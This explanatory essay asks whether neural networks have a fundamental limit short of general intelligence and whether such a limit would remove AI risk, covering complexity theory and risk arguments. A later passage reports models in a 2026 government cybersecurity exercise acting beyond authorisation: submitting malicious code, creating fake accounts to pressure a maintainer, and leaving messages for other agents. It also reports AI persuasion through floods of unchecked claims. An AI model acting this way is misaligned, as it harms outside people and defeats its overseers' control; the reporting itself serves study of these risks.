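# Could a fundamental limitation keep neural networks from general intelligence, and would that remove the risk?

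## What would count as a fundamental limitation of neural networks?

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple numerical units, and training on data sets the strengths of the connections between them. Neural networks run today's chatbots, translate text and recognise images. Some researchers argue that they can never reach general intelligence, roughly the ability to do most of the intellectual work that people can do, and some of them add that fears of dangerous AI are therefore groundless. The first claim is difficult to assess mainly because people say "never" on the basis of very different evidence, from a mathematical proof about a simplified model to a test that an earlier chatbot failed.

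### From a single unit to an agent

Each unit in a neural network multiplies each of its input numbers by a connection strength (a "weight"), adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the total, for instance one that turns negative totals into zero. It then passes the result to other units. A large network has billions of weights or more, which start out random. During training, a program runs an example through the network and compares the output with the desired one. It uses calculus to work out which direction to change each weight to make the error slightly smaller, then moves each weight a small step that way. After enough repetitions the network does the task, though often nobody can explain how.

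A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer mixes the numbers that represent a token with those for earlier tokens, in proportions that depend on the text. One pass through the layers produces one new token. The program adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. After training a model to predict text, companies usually train it further by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate well.

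Because the network's output becomes part of its input, the model can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and use them later. It can therefore make thousands of passes through its layers before answering a hard question. In an agent, an ordinary program scans the model's output for requests to run code, search for a phrase or save a note, carries them out, and adds the results to the model's input. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times. The saved notes serve as memory, since the weights usually stay the same while people use the model.

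### What the limit would have to put out of reach

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that general intelligence has no agreed definition. Some commentators deny that anyone will ever build it, while Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, has speculated that some current models already have a kind of it. These people may disagree only about what the term means, and not about what any machine can do.

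The oldest target is human-like behaviour. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test that a machine passes if a judge cannot tell it from a person in conversation. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) offers a stricter version, in which people cannot distinguish the machine's language from human language in any context, even when the judges are experts who check its knowledge and reasoning. A single permanent difference that judges could detect would keep networks from meeting this target. For example, if networks could never keep track of a long argument as people do, an expert would eventually notice. A limit that people share would not count, because it would not help a judge identify the machine.

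General intelligence can also be defined by performance at work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives a definition common in expert surveys: a system that matches or beats the typical person in most professions. It also mentions the charter of the AI company OpenAI, which sets a similar standard for economic tasks but leaves unclear what "most" means. To count as fundamental by this standard, a limitation would have to keep networks from matching typical people in a large share of occupations. A network with an obvious weakness could still qualify as generally intelligent if the weakness mattered in few jobs or someone found a way around it.

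Other definitions emphasise the ability to handle new situations. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) quotes the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who take intelligence to measure "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a well-known scheme that similarly counts learning new skills among the abilities of a general system. A machine that did every existing job from memorised patterns but struggled with any new one would meet the work definition and do badly on these. On this view, the limits that matter are those on learning and adapting. But Legg and Hutter's measure is a matter of degree, so a limit can lower a system's score without pushing it below any particular threshold.

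Here, general intelligence means the ability to do most of the intellectual work people can do, including work one was not prepared for, unless an argument uses another definition. This definition is adequate for discussion but far too imprecise for a proof. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ enormously in education and in the tools they have, and that nobody has fixed which tasks count, how to combine the scores, or how much time and computation each side gets. Anyone who wants to prove a theorem must therefore replace "human-level" with a precise criterion, and then argue separately that this criterion stands for intelligence.

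### Five kinds of argument

Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, restates well-known sceptical arguments about language models in terms of the theory of computation and sorts them into five kinds. All five concern "human-level language generation".

- Uncomputable: no program of any design could do it. Ada Lovelace's remark of 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could only do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" is an early example.
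- Intractable: a program could do it in principle, but the computation grows too fast with the size of the problem to be feasible. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that thinking requires solving the "frame problem", working out what an event leaves unchanged, which is intractable in its general form.
- Unlearnable: suitable weights exist, but training cannot find them from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy reads the AI researcher Yann LeCun's complaint that language models lack a model of the world in this way.
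- Unrepresentable: no setting of the weights would do it. The phrase "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender and colleagues coined, likens language models to n-gram models, which choose each word from the last few words alone and so cannot add two arbitrary integers.
- Category error: producing language is not a computational process at all, so no language model could do it even in concept. Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that training on the form of text "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning" belongs here.

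The first two kinds each have a firm version ("is uncomputable"), which needs a proof, and a hedged version ("may be uncomputable"), which is a conjecture. Guerzhoy counts Fodor's claim as hedged because Fodor does not claim that people always solve the frame problem exactly. Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorems and Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's thesis about complex systems would apply to every computer. A 2024 theorem by Iris van Rooij and colleagues is about learning.

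Guerzhoy's main finding is that a surprising number of the arguments are claims about learning, even when they sound stronger. This is because of the universal approximation theorems, which in their standard form show that a network with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. So when someone objects that language models have no model of the world, or cannot reason about cause and effect, the likely reply is that some setting of the weights would provide it. Whether training on text would ever reach that setting remains an open question.

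This finding partly reflects Guerzhoy's decision to treat any claim that language models lack some mechanism as a claim about learning by default. He concedes that translating informal arguments loses nuance. The approximation theorems also let the network grow to suit the task, so they do not show that one transformer with a fixed number of layers can handle inputs of every length. Some arguments about representation may therefore be better than the count suggests. Still, the reclassification means that a sceptic has to defend a limit on learning, which is always relative to some data and some training method, and both keep changing.

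Category errors differ from the other limitations because they need not restrict what a model can do. If meaning requires contact with the world, a model trained only on text means nothing by its words, even if it can do every desk job. Guerzhoy notes that Bender and Koller's version of this argument leaves open whether a model trained on images as well as text could learn meaning.

### How strong is the support?

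The best support for calling a limitation fundamental is an unconditional theorem. Guerzhoy gives the example of Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who showed in 1969 that single-layer perceptrons cannot compute certain functions. In the simplest case, a unit has two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when ax + by > t and 0 otherwise, where a and b are its weights and t is a threshold. Suppose it should output 1 only when exactly one input is 1. The inputs (0, 0) must give 0, so t ≥ 0. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) must both give 1, so a > t and b > t, and therefore a + b > 2t ≥ t. But then (1, 1) also gives 1, when it should give 0. No weights work, so no amount of training data can help. Adding a second layer of units removes the limitation.

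Many theorems about hard problems assume something unproven, usually that P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, illustrate the difference with Sudoku: a grid can be hard to fill in, but a finished one takes seconds to check. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are harder to solve than to check, but nobody has proved it. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow explains that a proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible set of neural network weights, and he does not expect to see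 one in his lifetime "by man or machine". After OpenAI and Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the problem, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt "not far". But in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow points out that circuits limited to addition and multiplication could be much weaker than ordinary ones, so the new technique does not carry over to P ≠ NP.

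Widely trusted assumptions sometimes fail. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that the logic puzzle 3-SAT requires at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some positive constant. Researchers derived many hardness results from it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts how OpenAI published an algorithm in October 2026 that, for any positive c, takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough. Those results immediately lost their support, although P ≠ NP was not refuted.

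The algorithm changed almost nothing in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in any computer's memory. Conversely, a theoretical limit may have little practical effect. P ≠ NP concerns the worst cases of a problem as it grows without end, and Fortnow remarks that it could be true while neural networks "work just fine on the problems we actually care about".

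Guerzhoy has a stranger objection to relying on P ≠ NP in this debate. Human beings are physical, and a physical process on Earth produced them. If P ≠ NP implies that no feasible process can produce systems with human-level language, then either P = NP or human beings appeared through an exponentially unlikely accident. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in the accident. It seems easier still to drop the premise that producing such systems is intractable. The objection applies only to claims about every physical process. It doesn't affect the narrower claim that text is a poor source to learn from, because evolution did not work by reading text.

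Conjectures are weaker evidence than theorems, and the two are easily confused. Guo (2026) keeps them apart in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong. Guo reports an unconditional theorem that a certain family of small, shallow circuits cannot compute modular exponentiation (raising a number to a power and keeping the remainder after a division), and presents it as progress towards the conjecture that transformers cannot simulate modular arithmetic. The theorem makes the conjecture more believable but does not prove it, because the theorem is about circuits rather than transformers.

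An observed failure is even weaker evidence of a fundamental limitation. It shows that a particular system, with particular training and instructions, got something wrong on a particular date. Showing that the failure reflects a fundamental limitation also requires a reason why more data, a bigger network or a different method would not fix it.

### Which system?

A proof of a limitation applies only to the kind of system it assumes. That system may be a single pass through a network with no written working, a network with a chain of thought, a network with tools such as a code interpreter, or any computer at all. Arguments about uncomputability concern all computers, whereas arguments about representation usually start from a single pass. Guo's thesis illustrates why the choice of system matters. Guo argues that once a problem takes too many reasoning steps, the number of layers and the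 width of a network limit its accuracy, and that no training can lift this limit. Guo puts the threshold between 19 and 31 steps for twelve transformer designs. But Guo also reports that systems with tools outperform models reasoning alone on a benchmark of software tasks, at about a third of the cost.

Consider the sentence "it cannot multiply long numbers", for two numbers of 50 digits each. In a single pass the sentence is true, and the proof is trivial. One pass yields one token, from a vocabulary of perhaps 200,000, and there are vastly more possible products than that. No weights could help. (Whether one pass can get a chosen digit from the middle of the product right is a better question, and the answer depends on details such as how precisely the network stores its numbers.)

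With a chain of thought, a network can do long multiplication as taught at school, in small steps that it can represent without trouble. The remaining problem is reliability. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400 one-digit products. If the model gets each one wrong one time in a thousand, independently, and never catches a mistake, it gets them all right about 67% of the time. Two 100-digit numbers take 10,000 products, and the chance of getting them all right falls to about 1 in 22,000. Someone watching would call that an inability, but the same model would succeed 99% of the time if its error rate fell to one in a million.

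The claim is false for a model with a code interpreter, which only has to copy the digits correctly into one line of code. It was never true of computers in general. The school method of multiplying two n-digit numbers takes on the order of n² steps, which a laptop can do easily, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a method that needs fewer than n log n steps.

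## If the limitation were real, would the danger be gone?

Suppose that mathematicians proved tomorrow that neural networks can never reach general intelligence. Some people would then stop worrying about an AI catastrophe, meaning the deaths of a very large number of people or a permanent loss of human control over the future. They would be relying on an argument that its supporters rarely write out in full:

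1. An AI system can cause a catastrophe only if it is generally intelligent.
2. Any generally intelligent AI system would have to be a neural network.
3. No neural network can be generally intelligent.
4. Therefore, no AI system will cause a catastrophe.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the three premises has to accept the conclusion. If an AI system did cause a catastrophe, it would be generally intelligent by premise 1 and a neural network by premise 2, but premise 3 rules out a generally intelligent neural network.

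But the argument works only if "generally intelligent" means the same thing each time. A sceptic can make premise 3 easier to defend by raising the standard, for instance by requiring that no expert could ever tell the machine's language from a person's. That makes premise 1 harder to believe, because a machine could miss the standard in some minor way and still be dangerous. Lowering the standard has the opposite effect. Much of the argument's appeal comes from using a high standard in premise 3 and a low one in premise 1.

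### "Artificial Intelligence without Fear"

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World: Artificial Intelligence without Fear* (2025) that the mathematics of complex systems prevents any machine from equaling human intelligence. In a follow-up essay, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they dismiss as hyperbole the idea that humanity is building "the tools of its own destruction".

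Their claim covers every computer program, so they don't need premise 2. If they are right, inventing a new kind of program would not help. But they still need premise 1, and they offer little support for it. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith concedes that machine learning can beat people in "completely rule-determined confined settings". Some dangerous work, such as finding flaws in software, takes place at least partly in such settings.

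A second argument in the same press release is that AI will never become uncontrollable because machines have no will, since every application rests on human intentions. But even if machines have no will, someone planning an attack could supply the goal and the judgement while a machine supplied skill and speed. Programs also do damage that nobody intends. Landgrebe and Smith's own essay uses outages at Amazon in March 2026 to illustrate what happens when companies deploy AI-written code that ignores the rest of the system. An outage is not a catastrophe, but in this example the machine's limitation caused the harm.

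### What a real limit would remove

A real limit would remove, or at least postpone, one danger: losing control to a system more capable than people at nearly everything. Such a system would be better than its opponents at planning, making money, breaking into computers and anticipating attempts to stop it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) compares it to an army of a million sped-up copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. A limit on all machines would remove this danger permanently, while a limit on neural networks alone would postpone it until someone found another method.

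The kind of limit matters too. If networks could never cope with situations unlike their training data, people in conflict with one would have a lasting advantage, because they could keep changing the situation. If networks could not produce new scientific ideas, they could not take over AI research, and people would still set the pace of progress. These are large benefits, since many warnings of human extinction are about losing control of AI. But neither limit would do much to reduce the harm people could do with the machines they already have.

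### Harm from systems that are not general

If premise 3 is true, no neural network in use in 2026 is generally intelligent, so any harm these networks can do is directly relevant to premise 1.

Persuasion helps anyone who wants votes or money, and it does not obviously require a machine to be good at everything. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages about it with a language model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in agreement with that of people who had chatted with a model about something non-political.

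The models beat elite debaters, including four world champions, even though the debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they caused (points) | The models' lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
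| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models' advantage seems to have come from volume. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell which ones were false. A limit on original thought would not affect this advantage, since a machine without it could still produce claims faster than any person.

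The last experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the opinion experiments five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers, and few voters will spend 14 minutes reading a stranger's arguments. A shift of 1.9 points is far from catastrophic, though it could decide a close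 election if it held outside the experiment and reached enough people.

There is also evidence that models can act harmfully without being asked to. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times on seven models. The models had internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of the runs a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. In its October account, AISI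 (2026) concluded that the incident caused no real-world harm.

No one had told the model to deceive anybody. Its goal of completing the exercise was enough to lead it to try. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, later recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The conditions were unusual, and errors in the set-up had made the exercise look impossible in some runs. AISI cannot say how common such behaviour would be under other conditions. But the case shows that a system can attempt a sustained deception without meeting any demanding definition of general intelligence.

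Several people who doubt that neural networks will become generally intelligent still see danger in them. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) examines three families of modern AI and concludes that deep neural networks are poor candidates for general intelligence. Sublime sees the threat in the "limitations, uses, and lack of regulations of our current models". The limitations are presumably dangerous because people will rely on the models for things they do badly. Landgrebe and Smith start from a similar premise but tell readers not to be afraid.

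The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the idea that bigger language models will lead to general intelligence, takes a similar position. In September 2026, he rejected a warning that humanity might not survive the next five years and complained that "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made matters worse, but he also wrote that AI was already causing harm and that many of its risks were real (Marcus, 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). A few weeks later, he predicted that AI would cause deaths and called self-regulation by the industry insufficient (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026) lists phishing, disinformation, surveillance and a recent wave of hacking among the harms, none of which requires a machine that matches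 people at everything.

A defender of premise 1 can fairly point out that most of the harms on Marcus's list are serious but not catastrophic. The evidence from 2026 shows that several of the abilities that might be needed to cause a catastrophe do not require general intelligence, but it does not show that current systems' abilities are enough to cause one.

### How high is the limit?

Suppose all abilities could be placed on a single scale. Let L be the highest level neural networks can reach, G the level of general intelligence, and D the lowest level at which a catastrophe becomes possible. Premise 3 amounts to L < G, but safety requires L < D. The second follows from the first if D is at least as high as G, which is what premise 1 amounts to. If D is lower than G, L could lie between them, in which case networks would be dangerous even though they could never reach general intelligence.

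We can't learn D from an impossibility theorem about general intelligence. Finding D means answering questions about weapons, computer security and human gullibility, which have little to do with the theory of computation.

Abilities don't lie on a single scale. A system may program better than almost anyone and still fail at something a child can do. To show that a limitation would remove the danger, a sceptic would therefore need to find an ability that networks provably lack and that every route to catastrophe requires. Planning over several years in changing circumstances is a plausible candidate, since a machine acting alone probably couldn't take control of a country without it. But a terrorist group that used a machine to help design a weapon could do the planning itself, so the limitation wouldn't block that route.

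Sceptics who doubt that neural networks can reach general intelligence sometimes accept that AI is dangerous anyway. *My argument against AGI*, an entry for a prize that a philanthropic fund had offered for changing its mind about AI, argues that there is no good reason to expect general intelligence from neural networks. In the discussion below it, one reader suggested that a machine could destroy the world without truly understanding anything. The writer replied, "I think current AI is already dangerous", and explained that the entry was only about whether general intelligence was possible in the foreseeable future. A reader then objected that the fund cared about threats to human existence, whatever anyone chose to call the machine. The writer was not sure what the fund cared about, but pointed out that the fund had defined general intelligence at some length and wanted to know when it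 would arrive. That is a good question, but answering it does not settle whether people are in danger.

### Networks combined with other programs

Premise 2 also has problems, because companies rarely use a neural network alone. It is unclear whether a network connected to a search program, a proof checker or a database still counts as a neural network. If it does, premise 3 has to cover the whole combination, and theorems about a bare network are not enough. If it doesn't, the combination might be generally intelligent without being a neural network, and premise 2 needs a defence, which people seldom offer.

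A checker can turn an unreliable network into a reliable system. Suppose a network finds a correct proof in one attempt out of a hundred, and a program rejects every incorrect one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. The network hasn't improved, but the user sees only a proof that passed the check. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

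Search uses the same idea before the answer is complete. A program tries many possible next steps, scores where they lead and continues from the most promising ones. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, works this way. Its network suggests and scores moves while a search program looks ahead, so the network only has to supply good guesses.

For some harmful purposes, people can check a network's output by trying it. A stolen password either works or fails, and a fraudster who contacts a million people can ignore everyone who doesn't reply. Repeated attempts help much less when each test is slow, expensive or likely to attract attention, as it would be for someone developing a biological weapon. So a network's unreliability gives the least protection where a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker.

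Another weakness is that a model with fixed weights doesn't learn from one job to the next as a person would, but outside memory can make up for this by carrying what one run learns into the next. During the July exercise, one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. AISI found that later agents discovered and used them.

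None of this proves that combinations will reach general intelligence. *My argument against AGI* describes proposals to add symbolic reasoning to neural networks, but its writer sees no better reason to expect those to succeed. If Landgrebe and Smith's argument is sound, it would also cover combinations, since a combination of programs is itself a program.

### A different method

Byrnes accepts that today's systems have a limit, and this makes him more worried. He expects that language models will never reach superintelligence ("not soon, not ever"), meaning an ability to work things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He doesn't argue for this belief. For example, he thinks they will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without any human help.

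Byrnes reasons that since people can do such things, some algorithm can too. The human cortex is more or less one learning system repeated many times, and a fairly small genome specifies the whole brain. With that one design, people went from the African savannah to farming, computers and rockets. Nobody yet understands how the cortex does it, which suggests to him that a powerful and fairly simple learning method remains to be discovered.

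Which premise Byrnes rejects depends on what "neural network" means. If it means today's language models, he accepts premise 3 and rejects premise 2. If it means any large network of trained units, his brain-like system might itself be one, and he would reject premise 3. Many people who say that "neural networks" have hit a limit are talking about language models, so even if they are right, the limit might not apply to the next kind of network.

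Byrnes also expects the new method to arrive with very little warning. Language models start by imitating human text, so they look impressive early. A brain-like system would start from nothing, as AlphaZero did, and most of the work would go into making it good enough for anyone to notice. He guesses that it would then take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years, to become superintelligent. The forecasting scenario *AI 2027* has millions of person-years of research between the same two points. He thinks training such a system might need no more than a single gaming graphics card.

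These numbers are one researcher's guesses, based on what he thinks the brain is computing. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that can make a lot of money. His claim that imitating human text has a "natural ceiling" at existing human knowledge is also open to doubt. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems that pair language models with programs that test their suggestions, have produced new mathematical results. Mathematics suits such systems unusually well because a computer can check the answers, so these results are weak evidence about whether language models could build companies. Still, they make his "not ever" less certain. His other claim, that a limit on one method is no evidence that other methods share it, does not depend on his view of language models.

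### Time to prepare, or complacency?

A limit on current networks would at least delay the loss of control to a superior machine. Byrnes thinks general intelligence is probably 5 to 25 years away, though he has little confidence in that estimate. Ten extra years would be valuable if people used them to learn how to make such systems safe and to set up institutions that could respond.

The delay would also tempt people to relax. If language models visibly stopped improving, governments might well cut back on safety work, and the public might conclude that the warnings had been false. But companies, having invested heavily in AI, would have every reason to look for a method without the limitation. A precise theorem could help them find one sooner by showing which designs to abandon.

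By Byrnes's estimates, anyone who waited for the new method to look impressive would have two years to prepare, or perhaps none. Watching large data centres would not help much if tens of thousands of groups had enough computing power. He also says that a shared dislike of language models can draw campaigners against the models into an awkward alliance with researchers who want to replace them with something more powerful. He concludes that safety research on the next method has to begin while that method still seems irrelevant.

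Marcus fears a different kind of neglect, in which talk of extinction draws attention away from fraud, surveillance and hacking. If he is right, a convincing proof that superintelligence is out of reach could improve policy by letting governments concentrate on harms that are already happening. This hope is reasonable only if the public takes the proof to mean that one particular danger is further away, not that AI is safe. The subtitle of Landgrebe and Smith's book, "Artificial Intelligence without Fear", encourages people to conclude that AI is safe.

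How much the delay is worth depends mostly on how suddenly the next method would arrive, and nobody has good evidence about that. If progress were gradual, people could postpone some of the preparation until they saw what they were dealing with, but they couldn't if Byrnes is right. When someone pointed out to Byrnes online that there was no guarantee AI progress wouldn't stall, he agreed but said a guarantee was "the wrong threshold".

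Some preparation is worthwhile whether or not the limitation is real. After the July incident, AISI decided to restrict internet access during tests, monitor models while they run, and design tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions. It advises organisations to be careful about accepting code from outsiders. These measures work against a language model, a combination of programs or a human criminal, and they are needed now because the models that misbehaved in July already exist.

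## What has been proved about what neural networks can compute?

Nobody has proved that neural networks cannot reach general intelligence. Since the 1960s, mathematicians have proved narrower results, showing that some designs cannot do certain tasks and that others can do every task in some large class. Most of the proven limits apply to networks that must answer immediately, without writing down intermediate results. A network that may write down such results and read them back can, in principle, compute anything a computer can, though often much more slowly.

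### Perceptrons

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about the trainable networks of the time. It is best known for the proof that a single unit cannot compute exclusive-or, which means outputting 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The unit's weights would have to satisfy four inequalities that contradict one another.

A second layer solves the problem. One hidden unit outputs 1 when x + y > 0.5, which means at least one input is 1. Another outputs 1 when x + y > 1.5, which means both inputs are 1. The output unit subtracts the second result from the first and outputs 1 when the difference exceeds 0.5. The hidden units give 0 and 0 for (0, 0), 1 and 0 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 1 and 1 for (1, 1), so the difference is 1 only when exactly one input is 1.

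The perceptrons in the book were stronger than a single unit. Each had a layer of fixed detectors, followed by one trainable unit that computed a weighted sum of their outputs. A detector could compute any function of the image points it received, and Minsky and Papert asked how many points a detector would need for different tasks. For parity, which means deciding whether an odd number of n points are on, they proved that at least one detector must receive all n. On a 20-by-20 grid, that detector would receive all 400 points and could compute parity without the others.

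To prove this, suppose no detector looks at more than k points, and average the weighted total over every way of rearranging the points. Rearranging them doesn't change whether the number of "on" points is odd, so the average must also fall on the correct side of the threshold. But the average depends only on m, the number of points that are on, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. To compute parity, this polynomial has to be below the threshold at m = 0, above it at m = 1, below it at m = 2, and so on up to m = n. That takes n crossings, and a polynomial of degree k can cross a level at most k times, so k is at least n.

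These theorems cover networks with one trainable layer. Minsky and Papert knew that more layers would make the networks more powerful, but they doubted that anyone would find a good way to train them. They called this their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and invited others to confirm or reject it. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which passes errors backwards through the layers to work out how to adjust each weight. Their multilayer networks learned exclusive-or and small cases of parity. Every large network today has many trainable layers, so Minsky and Papert's doubt was wrong, though their theorems still hold.

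### Universal approximation

Twenty years after *Perceptrons*, George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved the first universal approximation theorems. They showed that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function of inputs between 0 and 1 as closely as desired, if it has enough hidden units. The network's output has the form c₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + c_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N), where x is the input, σ is an S-shaped function, N is the number of hidden units and the other letters are weights.

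It is easy to see why this works with one input. A hidden unit with very large weights is almost a step, with an output near 0 below some point and near 1 above it. Adding up many such steps produces a staircase, which can follow any continuous curve if the steps are small enough. For example, the slope of x² never exceeds 2 between 0 and 1, so a staircase with 1,000 equally wide steps can stay within about 0.001 of it over that range.

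The theorem leaves out three things that matter here. The first is how large the network must be. For a function of ten inputs, a grid as fine as that staircase has 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, cells. Many functions need far smaller networks than this crude construction suggests, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network will fit on any computer.

The theorem also covers only a fixed function on a bounded range. A network made of units that turn negative totals into zero cannot approximate x² over all numbers, because it draws a line with finitely many bends. Beyond the last bend the line is straight, while x² keeps getting steeper, so the error eventually exceeds any limit. Text raises the same difficulty because it has no maximum length. The earlier parity theorem in *Perceptrons* raised a related question, since it concerns what happens as n grows. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*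 (2026) lists a transformer version of the approximation theorem among the early results. Sufficiently large transformers can approximate arbitrary functions from sequences to sequences, but how large they must be depends on the function and the length of the sequence.

Finally, the theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, so limits on learning have to be proved separately. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* notes that much of the research on transformers also focuses more on what they can express than on what they can learn.

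### One pass through a transformer

Researchers compare transformers with circuits of simple logic gates to find out what a single transformer can do as its input gets longer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and a majority gate when more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its input. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which measures how many steps must happen one after another.

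A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem whose inputs can be any length needs a separate circuit for each length n. TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays within a fixed limit as n grows, and whose number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Each gate may have any number of inputs. AC0 is defined the same way, but without majority gates. Even with limited depth, TC0 circuits can multiply, divide and sort numbers.

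One pass through a transformer stays within TC0. The network has a fixed number of layers, and in each layer every position carries out the same few operations simultaneously: it multiplies some numbers, compares its values with those at other positions, and takes a weighted average of their values. A small circuit of fixed depth can perform each operation. Averaging n numbers requires majority gates, because they can be used to count. Padding a majority gate's inputs with extra 1s or 0s makes it test whether at least k of the original inputs are 1, for any chosen k, and a row of such gates, one for each k, finds the exact number in parallel. Joining the circuits for all the layers gives a deeper circuit, but its depth still doesn't increase with the length of the text.

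This proof assumes that the network stores each number with about log n bits, which is about 20 bits for a text of a million tokens. This is a compromise between unlimited and fixed precision. With unlimited precision, a single number could hold an entire library, which isn't possible in a real network. If the number of bits stays the same at every text length, one pass can't compute anything outside AC0, because the network can't count past a certain point. In a common 16-bit format, for example, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, so a running total that goes up by 1 stops there.

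Real chips use a fixed number of bits, but real models also have a limited context window, the amount of text they can process at once. Numbering the positions in a window of 256,000 tokens takes only 18 bits. Logarithmic precision is therefore a reasonable idealisation of such a machine, though any statement about "every length" includes inputs longer than the machine can process.

### Shuffling five objects

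One problem that might be beyond a single pass is working out the final order of five cups in a row, labelled A to E, after a long list of instructions such as "swap the first two" or "move the last one to the front". There are only 120 possible answers, and each instruction is easy to follow. But the order of the instructions matters, so it isn't enough to count how often each one occurs.

A circuit can solve this by combining the instructions in pairs. It merges the first and second into a single rearrangement, the third and fourth into another, and so on, all at the same time. A thousand instructions become 500, then 250, and after ten rounds only one is left. The number of rounds grows as the logarithm of the length, which puts the problem in a class called NC1. In an NC1 circuit, no gate has more than two inputs, the depth may grow in proportion to log n, and the number of gates again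 grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in NC1 are not in TC0 (written TC0 ≠ NC1), but this has not been proved.

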